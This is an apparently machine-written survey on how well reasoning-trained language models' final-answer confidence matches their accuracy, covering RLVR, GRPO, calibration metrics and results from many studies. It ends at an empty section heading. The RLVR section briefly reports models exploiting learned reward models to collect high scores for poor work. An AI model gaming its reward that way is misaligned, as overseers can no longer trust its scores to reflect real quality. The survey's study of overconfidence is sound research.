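# Reliability and calibration of final answers from reasoning-trained language models

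## What a reasoning model's final answer is and how its reliability is measured

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. An ordinary model asked to do a sum may write the result immediately. A reasoning-trained model first writes out its working, called the chain of thought, which sometimes runs to tens of thousands of tokens. The final answer comes after the chain of thought and is the part that a grader marks or a user acts on, such as a number, an option letter, or a yes or no.

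Reasoning-trained models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the attempts that scored well. Some smaller models learn instead by imitating the output of a model trained this way. Reasoning-trained models do far better than their predecessors on hard mathematics and programming problems, so fewer of their users can check the answers themselves. Users who can't check the answers need to know how often the model is right, and it would help them almost as much to know which answers to doubt.

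A reasoning model generates its reasoning and answer as one continuous string. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides a response into a reasoning trace, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, with the confidence conditioned on the question, reasoning and answer. The answer depends on the reasoning because the reasoning changes the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but this mechanism doesn't guarantee that the answer follows logically from the reasoning.

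### Training on checked answers

After pretraining, a language model is usually called a base model and has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further, and for some years the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is unnecessary when a task's answer can be checked. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces it with a function that checks the answer. Such a function usually returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

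DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described how this works at scale. The Chinese company took a base model and trained it, under the name DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked examples. A template told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. In mathematics the model had to place its result in a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution; for programming problems a compiler ran the code against test cases. The reward added a mark for a correct answer to a mark for keeping to the format, with equal weight. No part of it judged the content of the reasoning. The company avoided learned reward models here because it had seen models exploit them, collecting high scores for poor work. Over the course of training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from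 15.6% to 77.9%. (DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model, went through further stages that included imitation of selected responses and rewards for human preferences, so one cannot put everything about its behaviour down to RLVR.)

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of complete responses, called rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16. Each rollout receives its reward, and the algorithm converts the reward into an "advantage":

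advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A rollout therefore counts as good or bad only relative to the other attempts at the same question. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 are right, each right rollout gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the rewards are identical and the question contributes nothing to the update. The update makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those of the others less probable, within a limit on how far one step may go. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs many more samples per question than its predecessors because the advantage is purely relative, and that this way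 of computing it has biases of its own.

*DeepSeekMath* describes a form of training that rewards only outcomes, regardless of the model's confidence, and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces faulty steps as strongly as sound ones when a rollout happens to end correctly, and a mistake at the end of a sound argument causes it to discourage all the sound steps before it.

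### Where a confidence comes from

A confidence is a number meant as the probability that a given answer is right. The simplest way to get one is to prompt the model to write down a probability along with its answer. Most papers call this stated confidence "verbalized confidence". It takes only a handful of tokens and works with any model, including those whose inner workings are not public. However, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the numbers shift with the wording of the prompt. They also conflate whether the model internally registers its uncertainty with whether it reports that uncertainty accurately. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a confidence stated before reasoning from one stated afterwards. Only the later number can reflect the answer reached in that rollout, since the earlier one is a forecast of how the attempt will go.

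A second source is the answer probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer, given everything written before them. If the output ends in the one-token answer "yes", for example, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) takes the probability of "yes" at that point as the confidence. Longer answers need a rule for combining token probabilities, and papers use different rules. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies token probabilities, so the confidence shrinks as the sequence grows. "Token-based confidence" can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

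Agreement is measured by asking the model the same question many times and counting how many rollouts give the same final answer. This requires neither access to probabilities nor asking the model how confident it is. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled several chains of thought per question, chiefly to raise accuracy, and noted that the samples also provide an estimate of uncertainty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples 50 responses per question. A simple rule or a second model reduces each response to its short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and the share of the most common answer becomes the confidence. This method needs 50 responses instead of one. It also tests the most common answer rather than the answer from a single rollout, and the most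 common answer can be considerably more accurate.

### Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and consistency

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Discrimination is the extent to which right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Consistency across runs is whether repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome.

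These are easy to confuse, as when a company offers a rising test score as evidence that its system has become more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. The predictable system is much easier to work with. The paper measures consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the system's success rate on a task over several runs. A task scores 0 if the system succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. This measure differs from agreement, since a model that gives ten different wrong answers in ten attempts is perfectly consistent in outcome but shows hardly any agreement.

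### The three standard measures, on one example

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives six answers with a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other four with a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right. Its accuracy is 60%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the bin at 0.9 confidence, 4 of 6 answers are correct, so the accuracy is 0.67 and the gap is 0.23. In the bin at 0.6 confidence, the accuracy is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1. The first bin holds 60% of the answers and the second holds 40%, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.18.

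The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The ten squared differences add up to 2.7, for a score of 0.27, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected squared difference is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Once the model has chosen its answer, the second term is fixed, and the first is zero only when q = p. For this reason, some researchers have built the score into the training reward.

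AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong answer does in 4, and 12 are tied, the AUROC is (8 + 6)/24, or about 0.58. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5. The treatment of ties matters when models often repeat the same few confidence scores. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence, so taken literally it would give 8/24, or about 0.33, in this example.

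If the model assigns a confidence of 0.6 to all ten answers, they fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.6, and the ECE is exactly zero. But a user can't tell from these scores which four answers to distrust. The table also includes the opposite case, in which the model assigns 0.99 to its six right answers and 0.95 to its four wrong ones.

| Confidence on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
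|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six (four right), 0.6 on four (two right) | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on the six right, 0.95 on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The last model's confidence scores are much too high, but they rank every correct answer above every incorrect one. Anyone who noticed this pattern could keep only correct answers by discarding those with scores below 0.97.

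The constant model has a better Brier score than the first model, as well as a better ECE. A decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy explains why. The Brier score equals the uncertainty set by the overall accuracy (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the first two rows), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution, which measures how well the model's confidence sorts answers into groups with different accuracy. The first model has a miscalibration penalty of 0.037 and a resolution of only 0.007, while both terms are zero for the constant model.

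In real data, choosing a confidence signal by ECE alone can favor the less informative one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated, internal and agreement-based confidence on 842 questions that had all three, with an overall accuracy of 28%. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement, but largely because it stayed near the overall average. In nine of ten experimental conditions, the adjusted stated confidence never rose above 0.50. Agreement had about twice the resolution and the best Brier score of the three, 0.147.

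Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how answers are binned. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses bins of equal width, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each. The choice matters more when confidence is spread unevenly over the scale, as it usually is. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most stated confidences fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100 out of 100. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, ECE on the multiple-choice test MMLU changed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. Small differences in ECE between papers are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in calibration.

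Opinions differ on whether calibration or discrimination matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is harder to interpret and less useful in deployment because it does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy. That is fair if the user must weigh a 70% chance of being right against the consequences of an error. But an operator with graded answers can correct the confidence scale afterwards, reading "0.95" as "0.6" if answers with that score were right 60% of the time. This correction cannot separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Poor discrimination therefore seems harder to fix, at least where suitable graded answers exist.

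### Why a falling ECE may mean little

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 for every answer and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.35. If further training raises its accuracy to 80% and it still states 0.95 every time, its ECE drops to 0.15, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Whenever confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so a one-point gain in accuracy lowers the ECE by one point if average confidence stays the same. A model that always states a confidence of 1 therefore has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy, which is only 0.05 at 95% accuracy.

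Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by RLVR on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. However, the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its ECE and Brier score both equalled the model's error rate of 0.37, as expected from a model that claims near-certainty every time. If the base model was overconfident throughout, as its figures suggest, its average stated confidence was about 0.93, and training pushed that up towards 1. The trained model's answer probability had a similar ECE, 0.36, but an AUROC of 0.72. It ranked the answers better than any other signal in the comparison, though its values were far too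 high.

Yaldiz and colleagues found the same effect with answer probability. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GRPO raised the accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-1.7B from 67.5% to 73.7%, while its ECE fell from 29.9 to 24.4 percentage points. They attribute the lower ECE mostly to the higher accuracy, because the confidences still clustered near 1, as they had before training. They recommend checking the distribution of confidences alongside the ECE, and treating a model whose scores all bunch together as uncalibrated for practical purposes.

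Ma and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so that underconfident answers don't distort the figure. This measure still depends on accuracy, because it equals the ordinary calibration error when a model is overconfident in every bin. A rise in positive calibration error while accuracy is also rising is strong evidence of growing overconfidence, but a fall is much less informative.

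High accuracy does not guarantee a low ECE either. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 performed second best of the models tested but had an ECE of 0.27, more than twice GPT-5.2's. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

### What researchers found before reasoning models

Overconfidence in language models predates RLVR. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's pretrained models, of up to 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and that calibration improved with size. Models that had gone through RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening their probabilities with a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) showed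 the same contrast on part of MMLU, where the model was closely calibrated after pretraining but much worse calibrated after the training that followed. Both results concern the probabilities of option letters. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined stated confidence and found that models trained on human preferences gave ratings clustered at the top of the scale, while the same models before that training had used more of the scale. The reward models appear to be part of the cause. Leng and colleagues gave one reward model pairs of identical good responses, with high confidence appended to one copy and low confidence to the other. It scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,884 pairs and the low-confidence copy higher in 89. The results were similar for bad responses.

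Stated confidence nonetheless seemed more reliable for a while. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested it on RLHF models of the day in *Just Ask for Calibration*, and its ECE was often half that of the models' own probabilities. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell only from 0.445 to 0.350, which is still very poor. Companies generally did not disclose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten sampled answers. They were therefore in effect comparing stated confidence with agreement among those answers. Asking the models to reason before answering did not improve the calibration of their stated confidence.

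Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why pretrained models should be calibrated. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by shifting some probability away from that answer in all such cases. Pretraining rewards this kind of improvement, so the miscalibration should disappear where the correction is easy to learn. To make the correction, though, the model must in some sense already represent the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token. This is plausible for a trivia question but not for a mathematics problem that needs a page of working, because the answer depends on working the model has not yet written.

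Over 650 evaluations, on models from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly supported this prediction. Base models that answered directly had well-calibrated agreement at nearly every size. Instruction-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Using a chain of thought disrupted calibration in mathematics even in base models. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but received only a modest share of the votes, so they were underconfident. Instruction-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these easy problems, but overconfident on competition-level ones. The theory applies to training by text prediction. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLVR, and it does not by itself determine whether the models will be overconfident or underconfident.

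## Six reasoning models compared with ordinary models, and the effect of thinking longer

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training improves a model's confidence by comparing six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with otherwise similar ordinary models. Three of the reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ) derive from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the researchers compared each with Qwen2.5-Instruct, the ordinary chat version of that base. They also compared GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, and Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, so the results concern reasoning training in general and not only RLVR.

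### Better calibration at nearly equal accuracy

Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain short factual questions. The other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two difficult multiple-choice tests. The factual questions are the most useful for comparing calibration because reasoning does little to improve accuracy on them. If a reasoning model has a lower ECE on these questions, greater accuracy alone can't explain it.

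The prompt told the model to reason its way to an answer, then to assess its confidence in that answer, and finally to choose one of ten labels:

| Label | Probability | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 0.0–0.1 | Better than even | 0.5–0.6 |
| Highly unlikely | 0.1–0.2 | Likely | 0.6–0.7 |
| Chances are slight | 0.2–0.3 | Very good chance | 0.7–0.8 |
| Unlikely | 0.3–0.4 | Highly likely | 0.8–0.9 |
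| Less than even | 0.4–0.5 | Almost certain | 0.9–1.0 |

Some reasoning models tended not to assess their own confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning that prompted them to do so.

On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct got 71.8% of the questions right with an ECE of 0.129, while R1-Distill-Qwen got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.042. The ordinary model chose one of the top two confidence labels more than 80% of the time. The reasoning model used more of the scale, and its accuracy almost exactly matched its confidence wherever that confidence was above 60%, but its confidence rarely fell below 55%. GLM-Z1 is an even clearer case, because on NonambigQA it was less accurate than GLM-4 (57.0% against 64.0%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

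The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because the reasoning models were also more accurate on those questions. On the mathematical part of SuperGPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 11.5 percentage points lower than Qwen2.5-Instruct's, but its accuracy was 10.7 points higher, which could explain nearly all of the difference. On the non-mathematical part, its ECE was 18.6 points lower and its accuracy only 6.8 points higher, so most of that improvement probably came from lower confidence.

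Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. They attribute this to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tended to answer "almost certain" when its result appeared among the options and "highly likely" when it did not and the model had to pick the nearest one, and these two labels were enough to separate many right answers from wrong ones. The count should arguably be 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen also had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094).

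A more serious problem with the count is that the paper prints identical figures, to three decimal places, for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on, across all six sets. Two separately released models are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. Excluding both models, the count is 21 of 24, or 20 with the stricter reading of ECE. The duplicated rows also contain the paper's main evidence that the same model is better calibrated with thinking on. A side experiment, in which the models chose a verbal label with no probability attached, has separate figures for Qwen3. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.169 with thinking off and 0.079 with thinking on.

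How one asks for the confidence matters a good deal. When the researchers asked for a plain number such as 0.95 instead of one of ten labels, most of the advantage in ECE disappeared, though the advantage in AUROC grew:

| Model and form of confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, ten labels | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
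| R1-Distill-Qwen, ten labels | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, plain number | 72.0% | 0.195 | 0.735 | 52.4% | 0.374 | 0.672 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, plain number | 72.1% | 0.184 | 0.806 | 47.7% | 0.380 | 0.770 |

When the models stated their confidence as plain numbers, three of the four reasoning models in this test had a higher ECE on NonambigQA than their ordinary counterparts, though two were only slightly higher. All four had a higher AUROC. The evidence that reasoning models are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones therefore seems stronger than the evidence that their stated confidence is closer to their actual accuracy.

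### What in the reasoning improves the confidence

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call slow thinking, which means considering alternatives, checking, and backtracking. They tested this explanation in three ways, using the factual questions.

They first cut each chain of thought at eleven points from start to finish and made the model answer at each. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as they had more of the chain to work from. The ordinary models showed no such pattern, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning. These results call for some caution because accuracy also rose a little, and because training may not have prepared the models to answer partway through their reasoning. But the rise in AUROC is hard to explain by accuracy alone.

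The second test edited the reasoning. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrote R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought with one ingredient missing, and R1-Distill-Qwen then answered on the basis of the edited text. One question asked which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order. In the original chain the model thinks of Denmark, wonders about Britain and Canada, considers Sweden and Norway, and returns to Denmark without being quite sure. The version stripped of alternatives and backtracking states that the order is associated with Denmark and concludes that the answer is Denmark. To remove the model's assessment of its own confidence, the researchers simply cut the chain before that part began. The results on TriviaQA were:

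| Chain of thought given to R1-Distill-Qwen | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain of thought | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives did not change accuracy but nearly quadrupled the ECE. This is good evidence that the model's confidence depends on the text it has written, particularly the alternatives in it. However, the edit removed all the reasoning against the answer and most of the length. A person who read only the case for one answer would also be too sure of it. So the test doesn't establish that a model would become better calibrated if it backtracked more.

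Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but raised its AUROC. It now labelled almost every answer either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were mostly right while those at 65% were mostly wrong. The hedges had apparently lowered the model's confidence in general without doing much to distinguish the wrong answers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a related result from 15,282 chains of thought by 15 models. Training to reason made self-correction and admissions of uncertainty more common, but the admissions were often either unrelated to whether the answer was right or associated with wrong answers. Such an admission is useful as a warning only when it is associated with wrong answers.

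In the third test, the researchers gave ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had them reason the same way. All three models improved on every calibration measure on both sets of questions. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, with accuracy almost unchanged. The other two models' ECE fell less, from 0.135 to 0.091 and from 0.118 to 0.096. Ordinary models can therefore get at least some of the benefit without further training, which supports the view that the way of reasoning matters, not just other changes from training.

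*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between the average results of instruction-trained and reasoning models on short factual questions, including TriviaQA. It attributes this to how little reasoning such questions need. This seems at odds with the clear gains that Yoon and colleagues found on the same kind of question. However, an average over different models can hide differences within matched pairs, and the two projects asked for confidence in different ways.

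### Better than ordinary models, and still overconfident

A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary model and still be far too confident. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen answered 49.1% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.195. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 69%. On the same assumption, Qwen2.5-Instruct had an average confidence of about 81% and answered 51.7% correctly.

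Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, examined only this absolute question. They tested four reasoning models through their developers' APIs: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. Each model answered five sets of questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers tried four prompts, which made little difference on average. Stated confidence was typically above 85%, even on wrong answers. Claude was the best calibrated overall and Gemini the worst. They included no ordinary models, so their results don't conflict with those of Yoon and colleagues.

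All four models looked well calibrated on the easy sets, where they got over 90% right. They all scored below 40% on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that GPT-4 had each answered wrongly at least once. Across the five sets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. A model that stated the same excessive confidence on every set would have a correlation of exactly −1. There are only five data points per model, but the figures suggest that Gemini, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini hardly lowered their confidence when the questions got harder.

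More recent comparisons show the same two patterns. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% across the question sets, but that stated confidence followed accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in the others. Reasoning models also gave finer-grained confidences, with 61.1% being multiples of five, compared with 91.4% for ordinary chat models. Models were sometimes underconfident, as on the easiest tasks in one set, where they stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time.

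Some current models are much better calibrated at their highest confidence level. On the proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, the gap between confidence and accuracy at that level was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Most of the other models were badly miscalibrated there. In forecasting, however, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting was worse calibrated than simpler models, according to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which drew its questions from prediction markets. Across the models in that test, forecasts with a stated confidence above 90% were wrong 20 to 30% of the time.

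There is some doubt about what stated confidence measures. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that it was generally a better predictor of whether a model would go on to commit to an answer than of whether the answer was right. This held for reasoning models too.

### Factual questions that the ordinary model declined

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, separated two kinds of reasoning training by comparing ordinary models, models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and models that had then gone through reinforcement learning. Their three models with 32 billion parameters were Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen and OR1-Preview, which is R1-Distill-Qwen after reinforcement learning.

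On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, attempted five times each, the ECE fell from 0.752 to 0.240 with imitation and then to 0.183 with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 9.7% to 65.7%, then fell to 51.3%. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 85%, 90% and 70%. Imitation lowered the ECE by making the model much more accurate, and may have raised its confidence slightly. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE despite the drop in accuracy, because the model's confidence fell more. Its AUROC also rose, from 0.813 to 0.928. This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that training on checked answers need not make stated confidence worse.

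On SimpleQA, by contrast, the ECE was 0.623 for the ordinary model, 0.702 after imitation and 0.624 after reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen was therefore worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct here, although it was better calibrated on the factual questions of Yoon and colleagues. SimpleQA is much harder, with accuracy around 5 to 7% for these models. Zeng and colleagues also asked for a percentage instead of a label, and in the earlier comparison most of the difference in ECE had vanished with that kind of prompt. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515. Its accuracy was only 8.3 points higher, less than half of the 19.1-point difference in ECE.

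The reasoning models also almost never declined to answer. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, FreshQA, the grader marked 2,492 responses from the ordinary model Qwen2.5-Instruct as not attempted, compared with 76 from R1-Distill-Qwen and 63 from OR1-Preview. On the questions that Qwen2.5-Instruct declined and R1-Distill-Qwen answered, R1-Distill-Qwen was right 3.7% of the time, with an average confidence of roughly 75%. DeepSeek-R1 got 11.4% of such questions right.

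This complicates the comparison of calibration, because the researchers computed ECE only over the questions each model attempted, and a model that declines hard questions is scored on an easier set. But the difference remains on questions that all the models of a given size attempted. At 32 billion parameters, the ECE was 0.591 for the ordinary model and 0.640 after imitation. These figures describe open models from early 2025, and current models decline questions at very different rates.

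### Thinking longer about the same question

Across different questions, longer reasoning goes with lower confidence. Zeng and colleagues found this on science questions, where longer reasoning also went with lower accuracy. The drop in confidence was largest in DeepSeek-R1. Calibration hardly varied with length up to about 10,000 tokens, but beyond that the smaller models were somewhat worse calibrated. Because harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, measuring the effect of extra thinking requires varying the amount of reasoning on the same questions.

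Yoon and colleagues used a crude method to extend the models' reasoning, adding the word "Wait" at the end so that the model would continue. This did not reliably improve calibration. Models that are better calibrated at the end of their own reasoning than at the beginning don't necessarily become better calibrated when they are made to continue.

Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini at low, medium and high effort and set comparable limits for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Averaged over all the questions, higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration, yet they conclude that deeper reasoning makes reasoning models more overconfident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and the ECE fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence rose by about 5 points, roughly half as much as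 accuracy.

Part of the case for the pessimistic conclusion rests on questions that a model got wrong at every effort setting. On these, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 percentage points between low and high effort, and Claude's by 2. But accuracy is zero in every bin of such a set, so the gap in each bin is simply the confidence:

ECE on questions all answered wrongly = average confidence on those questions

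This number rises when a model becomes more confident on questions it gets wrong, which can happen without its calibration getting worse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low effort, gets 60 right and states 60% confidence every time. At high effort, it gets those 60 and another 20 right, and states 80% every time. It is perfectly calibrated in both cases, with an ECE of zero, but its "calibration error" on the 20 questions it never gets right rises from 0.60 to 0.80. To judge whether the extra confidence was misplaced, we would also need to know how much confidence rose on the questions the model got right.

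The remaining evidence is better. On SimpleQA, higher effort raised accuracy slightly and ECE much more, measured across all questions. When the five sets were pooled, higher effort put more answers in the 90 to 95% confidence range, and a smaller share of the answers in that range were right. So more thinking did harm calibration where it couldn't supply the missing fact, but it helped on GPQA, where working through the problem produced more right answers.

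*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a more general harm, but its task is unusual. The United Nations' climate panel labels many of its statements from low to very high confidence, according to the evidence and the agreement among experts. The researchers hid the labels of 300 statements and asked models to guess them. They ran a similar test with an international agency's ratings of how strong the evidence is that various substances cause cancer. The models never reported how confident they were in their own guesses. A model that guessed "high" when the experts wrote "medium" misjudged the state of the science, but it might have reported low confidence in that guess if asked.

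Only Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with different limits on its thinking. With no thinking, it overestimated the experts' confidence in the climate statements by 6%, and with up to 384 tokens by 21.3%. For the cancer ratings, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little thinking, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Web search raised accuracy to 88.3%, but the published reports print each label right after its statement, so the model may simply have found the answers. The experiment shows that extra reasoning can push a model's judgement in one direction, but not whether it makes the model too sure of its own answers.

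A possible mechanism is that a model settles on a guess early and bases everything it writes afterwards on that guess. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose this in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, where they call it hypothesis lock-in, and predict that ECE should first fall and then rise as reasoning gets longer. Their evidence is weak. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model, to reason at four lengths on 47 trick questions, and only 42% of all the responses they collected were usable. The ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.104 and then fell to 0.050 and 0.015, nearly the reverse of the prediction.

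The figures are also inconsistent. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in that difference but not in the ECE. With the longest reasoning, average confidence was about 98% and accuracy was 73.9%, so the ECE must have been at least 0.24 if all the figures describe the same responses. Lock-in may well happen, but these data aren't enough to establish whether it does.

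### Longer thinking in newer models

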